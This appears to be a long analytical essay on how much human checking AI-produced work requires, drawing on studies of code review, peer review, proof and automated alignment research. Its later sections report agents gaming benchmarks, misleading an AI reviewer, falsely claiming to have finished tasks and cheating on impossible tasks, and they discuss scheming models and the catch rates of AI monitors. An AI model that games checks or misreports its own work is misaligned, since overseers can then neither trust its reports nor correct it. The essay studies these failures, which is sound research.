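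*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI involvement, a share that barely changed after agents appeared. AI-written changes were reviewed less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people account for it. Review seems to have declined most where AI wrote the most code. Among those the paper calls "fleet operators" of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, though in a fixed set of active projects it fell only to 40%. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined.

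### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly, whereas it should have risen if less review had let many more faults through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once He and colleagues allowed for how busy those developers were. This is the best evidence that the company could check less without letting many more faults through.

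But a revert happens only if a change is faulty, the reviewer misses the fault, and someone notices it later:

revert rate = share faulty × share missed in review × share noticed later

The revert rate can stay the same whether or not lighter review leaves more faults in the product. In an invented example, 10% of changes are faulty, reviewers miss 40% of the faults, and developers later notice and revert half of those. The revert rate is then 2%, and another 2% of changes leave an undiscovered fault in the product. Suppose a better model halves the share of faulty changes, reviewers miss 80% of the faults, and developers still catch half of those. Both figures stay at 2%, so the lighter review did no harm. Now suppose 10% of changes are still faulty, reviewers miss 80% of the faults, and developers notice only a quarter of those because the faults are subtler. The revert rate is again 2%,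 but the share of changes that leave an undiscovered fault rises to 6%.

He and colleagues' other figures do not show which of these happened. At the level of use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had risen 2.6-fold, and all pull requests 1.8-fold. The extra fixes may have been for old faults that developers finally had time to address, or for new ones in AI-written code. The merge rate looks stable, but the share of changes that never got merged rose from 9% to 15%. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they cannot rule out slower damage.

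The 85% merge rate is also much higher than the acceptance rates in METR's study, probably in part because the company's developers corrected the AI's code before submitting it or in response to comments, which METR's models could not do. Busy colleagues may also be more lenient than paid reviewers. The more of the difference these corrections explain, the more of the checking is done by the developers who submit the code, and counts of reviewers and comments don't measure that work.

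### From code written to software released

Demirer and colleagues looked beyond review to finished software. Using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, they compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers a year earlier, when fewer were using AI. They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; supervised agents, which edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a pull request. The table shows each generation's additional effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

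| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Adding the effects across a row gives the total for a developer who uses all three: about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. The 30% includes no effect from autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves.

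With autocomplete, developers wrote far more code but submitted only 11% more pull requests, and releases rose by about as much. With supervised agents, pull requests rose by 65% and releases by 20%. Much of the gain now disappears after developers propose a change. Review happens at that stage, but so do testing and decisions about what to release, and each release may also contain more changes than before. Demirer and colleagues did not measure review time, and their release figures cover only the minority of developers who had made a release shortly before adopting the tool.

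To estimate how tightly human work limits output, they fitted their model to the autocomplete results. At each stage of production, people combine the output of the previous stage with their own effort. The fit gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort, and a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage's output. With these values, if AI made code unlimited and human effort at the next stage stayed the same, output at that stage would rise by a factor of at most

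(1 − 0.75)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59

This supports the pessimists only while AI stays out of the later stage. Developers using supervised agents changed 187% more files, far above this limit, because the agents also do work at that stage. If AI systems could review code reliably, the limit on review would rise too. AI systems already review most changes at He and colleagues' company, but the data do not show how many faults they miss.

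Some of the gain also remained after review. Releases rose more with supervised agents than with autocomplete, but the increase varied widely by tool, from close to zero for Codex and GitHub's own agent to 29% for Claude Code. Standard errors were about 4 to 8 points, and different kinds of developers chose each tool.

More releases may not mean more value. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to roughly 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not grow, and the share with fewer than 10 ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. In the engineers' survey, 25% of the answers to one question described tasks that people would otherwise have put off or handed to someone else. A task that nobody would have done without AI replaces no expert hours, so counting it as work saved makes the cost-to-value ratio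 look too low.

### Newer models or more use

The generations in Demirer and colleagues' table are kinds of tool, so to isolate the effect of better models, they followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on commits declined and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the newest models, and rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change during the period, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, more than practice, drove the increase in commits, but they did not run the same analysis for review.

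He and colleagues tried a similar test at their company and got implausible results. Their estimates implied that output fell by about 12% after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell by another 19% after Opus 4.5, and then rose by 85% after Opus 4.6. As a check, they ran the test on a made-up model release in August 2025 and found a drop of about 21%. The method was picking up other changes at the company, where monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026.

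The company's records do not show which model each developer used. He and colleagues doubt that knowing this would be enough to isolate a new model's effect, because developers took up each model over several months while also using AI more. Any change in reviewing time over those months would be hard to attribute to the model for the same reason, and developers who trust a newer model may also give it larger tasks.

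## What must be held constant between model generations

Giving a newer model larger tasks can raise the cost-to-value ratio even if the model is better than its predecessor at everything. In an invented example, an older model does tasks that would each take an expert 4 hours. A newer model does the same tasks and then moves on to 8-hour ones.

| Model and tasks | Checking time | Acceptance rate | Cost-to-value ratio |
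|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 4-hour tasks | 60 min | 50% | 0.50 |
| Newer model, 4-hour tasks | 40 min | 80% | 0.21 |
| Newer model, 8-hour tasks | 150 min | 50% | 0.63 |

When the tasks stay the same across model generations, the ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.21 because this work now takes less checking. The ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.63 if the tasks grow with the models. This second series measures how much checking people now do for each hour of work they hand over, so it is the one a manager needs when deciding how many reviewers to hire.

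The growing series doesn't compare the two models, because the older one never tried the 8-hour tasks. Suppose its outputs on them would have taken 180 minutes to check and reviewers would have accepted 20%, for a ratio of 1.88. Then the newer model would be better at both task lengths, and the ratio would have risen only because people moved to harder work. Switching to the newer model on the 4-hour tasks multiplies the ratio by 0.42, and moving that model to the 8-hour tasks multiplies it by 3, for an overall rise of 25%. Economists have the same problem when they compare prices between years in which people bought different goods. They can price each year's basket in both years, and a study of checking can likewise give both sets of tasks to both models.

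If reviewers are scarce, moving to longer tasks may be a mistake. With 100 hours of reviewing time, the newer model yields 480 expert hours of accepted work on 4-hour tasks and 160 on 8-hour tasks. The team might be able to split each 8-hour task in two. Checking both halves would take 80 minutes and yield an expected 6.4 hours of accepted work. The team could spend another 2 hours and 40 minutes splitting the task and making the halves fit before the ratio of time spent to accepted work reached 0.63, the ratio for the unsplit task.

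A frozen set of tasks eventually stops being useful. Once reviewers accept nearly every output, only checking time can still change, and by then the tasks may have leaked into training data or become too small for anyone to care about. A growing set needs a rule for how fast to grow. One option is to give each model tasks of the length at which reviewers accept half of its outputs. The ratio is then twice the checking time as a share of task length. In the example, which uses this rule, that share rose from 25% to 31%.

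### Whether checking time grows in proportion to the task

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, predicts that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Liang treats a task as E small decisions. A share ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI system cannot reliably predict what the person wants. People specify what they want, check the output, correct errors and split the task into pieces, and each of these takes effort in proportion to E:

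human effort = (ν + checking + correction + splitting, each per decision) × E

A better model lowers the numbers in the brackets, but doubling the task still doubles the effort unless all of them reach zero. Liang acknowledges that this follows from the assumptions. The paper's simulations use the same assumptions, so their agreement with the prediction is not independent evidence.

The assumption about checking is that a reviewer must inspect at least a fixed share of any output. This holds for a reviewer looking for a single fault, but it may not hold for one who only has to accept or reject the output. For example, if 4% of the claims in an output are wrong, about 57 random checks have a 90% chance of finding an error, whether there are 1,000 claims or 10,000. According to Liang, the prediction would fail if a program checked the output, the AI system learned the person's wishes during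 the task, or one high-level instruction settled many smaller decisions.

Even if the prediction is right for every model, the ratio can fall from one generation to the next. Liang calculates how often a person has to step in to keep at least an 80% chance that everything since the last check is correct. If the AI gets 95% of decisions right, the person must check after every 4 decisions. At 99% the interval is 22 decisions, and at 99.9% it is 223. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the interval about ten times longer, although Liang expects it to lengthen only slowly as models improve. If tasks also become ten times longer, the number of checks per task stays the same.

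To test the prediction, researchers can fit a line for each model separately:

log(checking time) = a + b × log(task length)

If b is 1, checking time is proportional to task length. If b is 0.8, doubling the length raises checking time by 74%, and the ratio falls by 13% if the acceptance rate doesn't change. On Liang's account, a newer model should lower a and leave b at about 1. Liang's formula includes other effort besides checking, so a full test would also record the time people spend on instructions, corrections and splitting tasks.

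The slope can be misleading if part of the checking time is the same for every task. Suppose each review takes 20 minutes of background reading plus 6 minutes per hour of task length. Reviews then take 26 minutes for a 1-hour task, 68 for an 8-hour task and 260 for a 40-hour task. The slope is 0.46 between 1 and 8 hours, which looks like strong evidence against Liang, but it is 0.83 between 8 and 40 hours and approaches 1 as tasks get longer. Quick rejections can have a similar effect. If more of the long outputs are hopeless and reviewers dismiss them in minutes, average checking time will level off even though sound long outputs take as much work to check as before.

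The test also needs a wide range of task lengths. If reviews of equally long tasks typically differ in duration by a factor of two, and task lengths are spread evenly on a log scale from 1 to 32 hours, about 100 reviews would give an 80% chance of telling a slope of 0.8 from a slope of 1. With lengths from 1 to 4 hours, it would take about 600. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between two models' slopes takes twice as many reviews for each model.

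### Tasks that look impossible to check

Researchers may leave a task out of the study because they can't see how to check it, and sometimes that is because current models do it so badly. Suppose four successive generations of models try to rebuild a published experiment, and meet 4, 11, 17 and 20 of the 20 requirements on a checklist. If a reviewer accepts only attempts that meet all 20, the cost-to-value ratio is infinite for the first three generations, and the ability seems to appear suddenly in the fourth. The checklist would also have looked useless at first, because nearly every attempt failed nearly every item, so it hardly distinguished better attempts from worse ones. By the third generation it would distinguish them well, although neither the task nor the checklist had changed.

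A study should therefore keep such tasks and record both how many requirements each output meets and how long repairs take. It can also report the inverse of the ratio, accepted expert hours per hour of checking, which is zero rather than infinite when reviewers accept nothing.

This argument works best for tasks like rebuilding an experiment, where someone who knows the right result can write the checklist. Nobody can write a checklist in advance for an original idea, so progress on rebuilding experiments doesn't show that original ideas will become checkable. Partial progress may also save no work, because an output that meets 17 of 20 requirements is of little use to someone who can't tell which three are missing.

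### How people change along with the models

Outside experiments, people choose which tasks to delegate. They tend to start with those they expect a model to do well and add harder ones as models improve, which raises the ratio. The ratio can also fall if people stop delegating work that is tiresome to check, because average checking time drops even though no output has become easier to check. A study can measure these effects by logging every task that comes up, delegated or not, and giving a random sample to the model. However, people may not cooperate, as METR found with some developers in its second trial.

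The volume of work changes too. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), the journal *Organization Science* has received 42% more submissions since ChatGPT came out, and its editors think papers written largely by AI account for almost all of the growth. A reviewer with 42% more papers and the same hours has 30% less time for each. A fall in review time per paper over that period would therefore not show that papers had become easier to judge.

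Reviewers' standards also add noise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Judging whether code is usable probably involves less taste than choosing conference papers. But if each generation of models gets different reviewers, a difference between the reviewers could easily look like a difference between the models.

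Assigning outputs to reviewers at random controls for differences between reviewers, but not for changes in standards over the years. To detect those changes, each round can include some of the older model's outputs, unlabelled and sent to reviewers who have not seen them before. If reviewers accepted 50% of these in the first round and accept only 40% now, standards have risen, and the newer model's acceptance rate understates its improvement.

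Practice has a similar effect. In Jain and colleagues' study, people judging factual claims were slower and more accurate in the third wave than in the first. If the researchers had used an older model in the first wave and a newer one in the third, the newer model's outputs would have seemed to take almost twice as long to check as the older model's. Mixing outputs from both models in every session avoids this problem.

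Reviewers' trust in a model is harder to hold constant, because it is part of real use. Reviewers who know that an output comes from the latest model may check it less. Researchers can hide the model's name to measure how much checking the output needs for a given level of confidence, then reveal it to other reviewers to measure how much checking people do. Comparing the two conditions can estimate how much of the time saved comes from trust alone.

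Reviewers also change their tools, often without telling anyone. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites an analysis of ICLR 2026 reviews in which an AI detector classed about 21% as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. Such detectors make mistakes, but even if the true figures are much lower, any difference in reviewing times between 2022 and 2026 partly reflects the difference between people working alone and people using AI assistants.

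### What machine checking costs

Some people who write machine-checked proofs about software have proposed a measure called verification burden, the cost of proving a program correct divided by the cost of writing it. If an AI system uses 100 tokens (the chunks of text that AI companies charge for) to write a program and 1,000 to prove it correct, the burden is 10. Human projects have high burdens too. The proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years, while writing it took four or fewer, so the burden was at least 5.

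Verification burden helps with budgeting for proofs but can mislead as a measure of progress. Suppose a model writes a program for $2 and proves it correct for $20, and a newer model writes it for $0.50 and proves it for $10. The burden has doubled from 10 to 20 times the cost of writing the program, although the proof costs half as much. If the program replaces 10 hours of an expert's time at $120 an hour, either proof costs less than 2% of the work's value.

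Actual prices show the same problem. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to write misleading news articles and had an AI agent with web search check the facts. On average, checking an article cost 12.4 times as much as writing it.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing, US cents | Checking, US cents | Checking ÷ writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
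| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |

Checking costs between about 15 and 22 cents, while the cost of writing varies more than 30-fold. Almost all of the spread in the ratio therefore comes from what companies charge for their models. A price cut on Grok would raise its ratio without making its articles harder to check.

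Machine checking costs roughly 18 cents per article, far less than human checking. An hour of a person's time at $30 would pay for about 170 such checks. But the agent could search only public information, so it could not settle claims that required an expert or private records. Huang and colleagues also estimated its costs from transcript length and the number of searches, not actual bills. Their figures cannot give a cost-to-value ratio, because a misleading article replaces no useful work.

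### Preferred reviews and caught errors

Cheap machine checking lowers the ratio only if the checks are good, and there are several ways to judge their quality. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared AI reviews of academic papers with human reviews from rapidPeer, a university service that pays reviewers to comment on drafts. Inside Higher Ed reports that they had Claude Opus write a matching review for each of 134 human reviews, which covered 124 papers. GPT-5.5 rated the AI review better in every pair. Three former journal editors ranked ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

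Ten pairs is a small sample, and the judge that saw all 134 was a language model. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, considers the paper provocative but says it does not support its headline claims. The bigger limitation for measuring the cost of checking is that the judges did not know which faults the papers contained, so a thorough, well-organised review can win a comparison and still miss the one error that invalidates the paper it reviews.

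King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviewers. An editor would instead read the paper, an AI review and the author's reply to the review. This would save the reviewers' time but add the time authors spend answering the AI's comments. The authors' time belongs in the numerator of the ratio if their replies help the editor decide.

Planted errors are better evidence of what AI reviewers catch. According to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a team led by Ruslan Rust gave 15 language models the flawed papers from the *BMJ* trial that Schroter and colleagues analysed. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers, and even the weakest model found more than half. The models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes. On 58 clinical trials published in 2026,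 the detection rate reached 99%, so the models were probably not just remembering discussions of the old experiment. The comparison with people is unfair, since nobody had asked the original reviewers to list every error.

False alarms can use up much of the time that such a reviewer saves. *SciReview*, a benchmark of planted errors in scientific texts, reports that GPT-5.4 found 62% of them on average. When a single false alarm disqualified a whole run, its score fell to 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which experts rated highest for overall quality, scored 45% under the same rule. The model that finds the most errors may therefore not save people the most time.

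Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of how long it takes to assess an AI reviewer's comments. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A criticism counted as fully sound if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on this measure, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper, although the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human. The rating took 469 hours, or 9.5 minutes per criticism. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, so an expert would need about 40 minutes to assess each review.

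Those scientists also rated importance and evidence and wrote comments, so a user who only wanted to know whether a criticism was correct would need less time. Still, 9.5 minutes is much longer than the one minute per comment assumed earlier for Litvak's psychology papers. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each of those papers, so at 9.5 minutes per comment, a person would need about eight hours to sort the comments on one paper.

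### What a formal proof leaves to check

Formal proof can almost eliminate false alarms and missed steps, but someone still has to check that the proved statement is the one the user cares about. In Liang's terms, a proof can bring the cost of checking each decision close to zero, but it doesn't reduce the share of decisions where only the user knows what they want.

How much checking a proof saves depends on how the statement being proved grows with the program. A person can check the statement "The program returns the same numbers in ascending order" in the same time whether the sorting program has ten lines or a thousand. But a statement of everything a hospital's scheduling software should do may be nearly as long as the software itself. A change to the program can also break its proof, which then has to be repaired. Building specialised proof tools takes a lot of work at first but makes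 later proofs easier, so a study that measures only the first project will overestimate the effort proofs require, and one that starts after the tools exist will underestimate it.

AI systems can also write the formal statement, but people then have to check whether it is right. One way to check is to have a model write two versions and accept them if a solver shows that they mean the same thing. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested how often this fails because both versions are wrong in the same way. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, pairs of wrong versions agreed 25.2% of the time when both were in the same formal language and 21.9% when they were in languages chosen to be different. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

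Using two languages helps, but some wrong statements can still pass. If both versions are wrong for one HumanEval+ task in ten, about 2% of all tasks would pass with a wrong statement, and a flawless proof would then certify a program that does the wrong thing. That rate may be tolerable for most software, but a team that needs a lower one has to have people read the statements.

### Errors that author and checker share

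The same problem arises whenever AI systems check one another. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when one model writes code and a related model reviews it without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can check only whether the code is consistent with itself. Because the two models have similar training, the reviewer may also fail to detect the first model's mistakes.

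The chance that two reviewers both miss a fault is

joint miss rate = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two AI reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If the second instead misses 60% of the faults that the first misses, together they miss 12%. Adding the second reviewer then cuts missed faults by 40% instead of 80%.

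*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, which matters when comparing generations. Hypothetically, if two older models each miss 30% of faults, and the second misses 35% of those the first misses, together they miss 10.5%. If two newer models each miss only 15%, but the second misses 75% of those the first misses, together they miss 11.3%, slightly more than the older pair, even though each newer model misses half as many faults on its own.

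AI reviewers also raise similar points. In the study by Kim and colleagues, criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Low overlap among people may reflect different interests as well as different abilities, and overlap in what reviewers notice doesn't directly measure overlap in what they miss. In Litvak's tests, pooling comments from different systems turned up errors that repeated runs of GPT-5.5 had missed. Adding different models was clearly worthwhile there, although each one also added comments that someone would have to read.

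Tests that use errors planted by a person or an unrelated model may overstate how well an AI reviewer checks a related model's work, because the reviewer is most likely to miss the faults that the related model makes itself. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, for instance, was less reliable on outputs from the company's own stronger models. Researchers should therefore test an AI reviewer separately on natural faults from its own model family and from others.

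### A fair comparison

A fair comparison between two generations would give both models a fixed set of tasks and a set expanded to match what people now delegate. Reviewers would get randomly assigned outputs without the model's name. Some reviewers would use the same tools in every round, and others would use the best tools currently available. This makes eight combinations of model, task set and tools.

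| What varies | What stays the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Older or newer model | Tasks and tools | Whether the same work has become cheaper to check |
| Frozen or growing tasks | Model and tools | How much extra checking larger tasks require |
| Fixed or current tools | Model and tasks | How much time better tools save, and how many errors they let through |

For each review, researchers would record the reviewer's minutes, the verdict, any repair time, the machine cost and whether the reviewer missed a known fault. They should report token counts alongside the dollar cost, so that a price cut doesn't look like progress in checking. They also have to compare miss rates, because current tools could save time simply by leading reviewers to stop early.

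Random assignment is feasible even in a large, busy review process. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML, another major machine-learning conference. Keeping the tools fixed may be harder, since companies change or withdraw the AI assistants they host. To use the same assistant in three years, a team would have to choose a model it can download and run itself, and save the model, instructions and software together.

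A hundred reviews for each of the eight combinations would take roughly 1,430 hours and cost about $172,000 at $120 an hour. This assumes an average review of about 1.8 hours, based on the review times from the invented example, including the 180 minutes for the older model on 8-hour tasks. Dropping the older model's 8-hour tasks would save 600 hours, but researchers could then no longer tell whether a rising ratio came from the newer model or from the larger tasks.

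## Whether results carry over to alignment research

Seeded-error studies and sandwiching experiments require someone who knows the right answer, and review times mean little without an error rate. Sceptics can therefore accept all the results from software and office work but doubt that they apply to alignment. Nobody has a set of advanced models, some known to be safe and others known to be dangerous, for testing the people who review safety assessments. If the most important alignment research has no ground truth, researchers can measure the effort of checking against the usefulness of the work only in less important research.

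### How a safety assessment can go wrong without sabotage

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, develop this objection in detail in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). For the sake of argument, they assume that no AI system is scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps human researchers align the next. The work ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the risk looks low, developers release the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

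Such an assessment depends on judgement. Developers cannot put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests, weaker models trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone must then judge how much a good result on a substitute reveals about the model itself. Bowkis and colleagues class this as a hard-to-supervise task. As an example of flawed judgement in science, they point out that 19th-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without evidence for it.

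If people train agents on their own flawed judgments, the agents will make mistakes that those people tend to overlook. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes, but people may not get a chance to correct a flawed safety assessment.

Human researchers make undetected mistakes too, so the argument needs a reason to expect worse from AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues give five:

- Training rewards whatever reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss.
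- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so the same fault can run through many studies.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and connections between studies become harder to spot.
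- A solution for very advanced AI may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

These are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples, but they concede that people can currently catch many such errors easily. Researchers can test some of the predictions on work with known answers, but they can't do this for arguments that nobody can follow. For instance, they could plant human mistakes and AI mistakes of equal severity in the same reports and compare how often reviewers miss each kind.

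### When sound studies share an assumption

An assessment that combines several studies can be wrong even if every study is correct. Suppose a team starts with a 50% probability that a new model is scheming. Ten studies then each produce a result that is twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the odds of scheming halve ten times and the probability falls to about 0.1%.

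Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a scheming model would do as well in the studies as a safe one. Then

odds of scheming = 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

which is a probability of about 9%, some 90 times higher. Another ninety favourable studies based on the same theory would leave it at 9%.

All ten studies could pass a careful review in this example, so a cost-to-value ratio calculated study by study would not reveal the problem. The checking cost should also include the time people spend looking for shared assumptions, which may grow faster than the number of studies. Ten studies form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. At five minutes per pair, comparing them takes under 4 hours for ten studies and over 400 for a hundred. Liang predicted that human effort would grow in proportion to the size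 of the task, but this part would grow roughly with the square of the number of studies. Comparing pairs may not be enough, since Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of studies can be interdependent even when no two of them are.

The team could shorten the work by having an agent pick out the few most important studies, but then people have to trust the agent's choice. Or the team could list the main assumptions and check each study against the list. With six assumptions and a hundred studies, that takes 50 hours at the same pace.

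But a list contains only the assumptions someone has thought of. A comment on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the LessWrong post about the paper, gives an example from aviation in the 1980s and 1990s. Aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did what the specifications required. Engineers had plenty of reliability data, but it took human-factors researchers from outside the field to question whether meeting the specification was the right test of safety.

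### Not knowing what to look for

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, thinks that problems like this are normal whenever people delegate work. He contrasts his view with that of alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who, as Wentworth understands him, believes that checking a solution is generally easy. If Wentworth thoroughly researched something he has bought for his house, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he expects he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He bought these things anyway because he did not know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects alignment research from AI systems to be bad in ways that are similarly hard to notice.

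If he is right, a review may be quick only because the reviewer knows too little. Suppose a safety test can fail in ten ways, each of which takes 15 minutes to rule out. A reviewer who knows about four of them finishes in an hour, while one who knows all ten needs two and a half. The first review takes 60% less time but leaves six possible failures unchecked, and giving that reviewer more time would not help. Planted errors would expose the gap only if whoever planted them knew about the other six.

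One good objection from readers who replied to Wentworth is that anyone can find flaws in anything with enough effort, so the test should be whether delegating is still better than doing the work yourself. Someone with a mediocre refrigerator is much better off than someone who tried to build one. The cost-to-value ratio makes this comparison, though a safety assessment with a hidden flaw could do far more harm than a bad refrigerator.

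The other objection is that a reviewer can send back anything unclear, so the only dangerous outputs are wrong ones that the reviewer confidently accepts. One commenter expects a good reviewer to make few such mistakes. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment accepted most of the model's wrong answers, but they were laypeople with a few minutes per question. A better test would take a random sample of outputs that qualified reviewers had accepted and pay specialists to spend far longer checking each one. With 50 outputs and a week of work on each, this would take about 2,000 hours.

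### Alignment failures that have benchmarks

Much alignment research has a standard to check it against. Carlsmith is optimistic about experimental work because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. For this kind of work, a ratio would help a team decide how many reviewers to hire and which tasks to delegate, even if the team could learn nothing from it about conceptual work.

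Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an early project of this kind, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise a single numerical score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would correct ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

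Three to five benchmarks scored the methods for each failure. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share of improvement = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. If a method achieves 80% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 5% on another, the ordinary average is 42.5% but the geometric mean is 20%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

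For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the researchers could not, and because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

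The benchmarks save people reading time. At an hour per method, reading all 150 would take 150 hours, but a team that trusts the scores can read only the winner. The team also has to count the time spent building the benchmarks. If that takes 100 hours and reading the winner takes two, the first accepted method requires 102 hours of human work. If the same benchmarks serve five generations of models, the average falls to 22 hours per accepted method. Chen and colleagues warn that benchmarks need adjusting as models improve, so the real saving would be smaller. They estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, but they don't report in the main text how many hours people spent checking.

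The work saved is also hard to express in expert hours. Eight hours of a researcher's time did not produce a method as good as the agents', so a study would have to measure how long researchers take to match the agents' score when they can keep revising.

### Cheating, and what the benchmarks leave out

Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to search the records of 1,601 runs for cheating and excluded 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted.

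These are only the cases that the monitor caught. If it catches 80% of cheating, the true share is about 3%, and if it catches 20%, about 12%. Planting known cases of cheating in the records would show which catch rate is closer. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a monitor that did well here might do worse against agents that try harder.

They also tried something closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, using one model to align a slightly more capable one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, so this result cannot show how the model would behave in situations the audit does not cover.

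Chen and colleagues say that their results "may not generalize to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research". In the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they write that an "objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper's wording seems more accurate because it refers only to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance, and people still have to choose what to test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no benchmark for a failure nobody has noticed.

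Carlsmith replies that automating empirical research would help automate the rest. But *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, argues that the main limit on automated alignment research is the capacity of institutions, not the ability of models. If so, checking benchmark work could come to take very little effort without much speeding up research that has no benchmarks.

### Open-ended research that experts rejected

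Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, got expert verdicts on harder work. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The people who had written the papers then reviewed the agents' answers as they would a conference submission. One question, which bears on safety, is whether researchers can break a model's "personality" into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other is how to detect when a model that analyses tables has become unreliable on new data.

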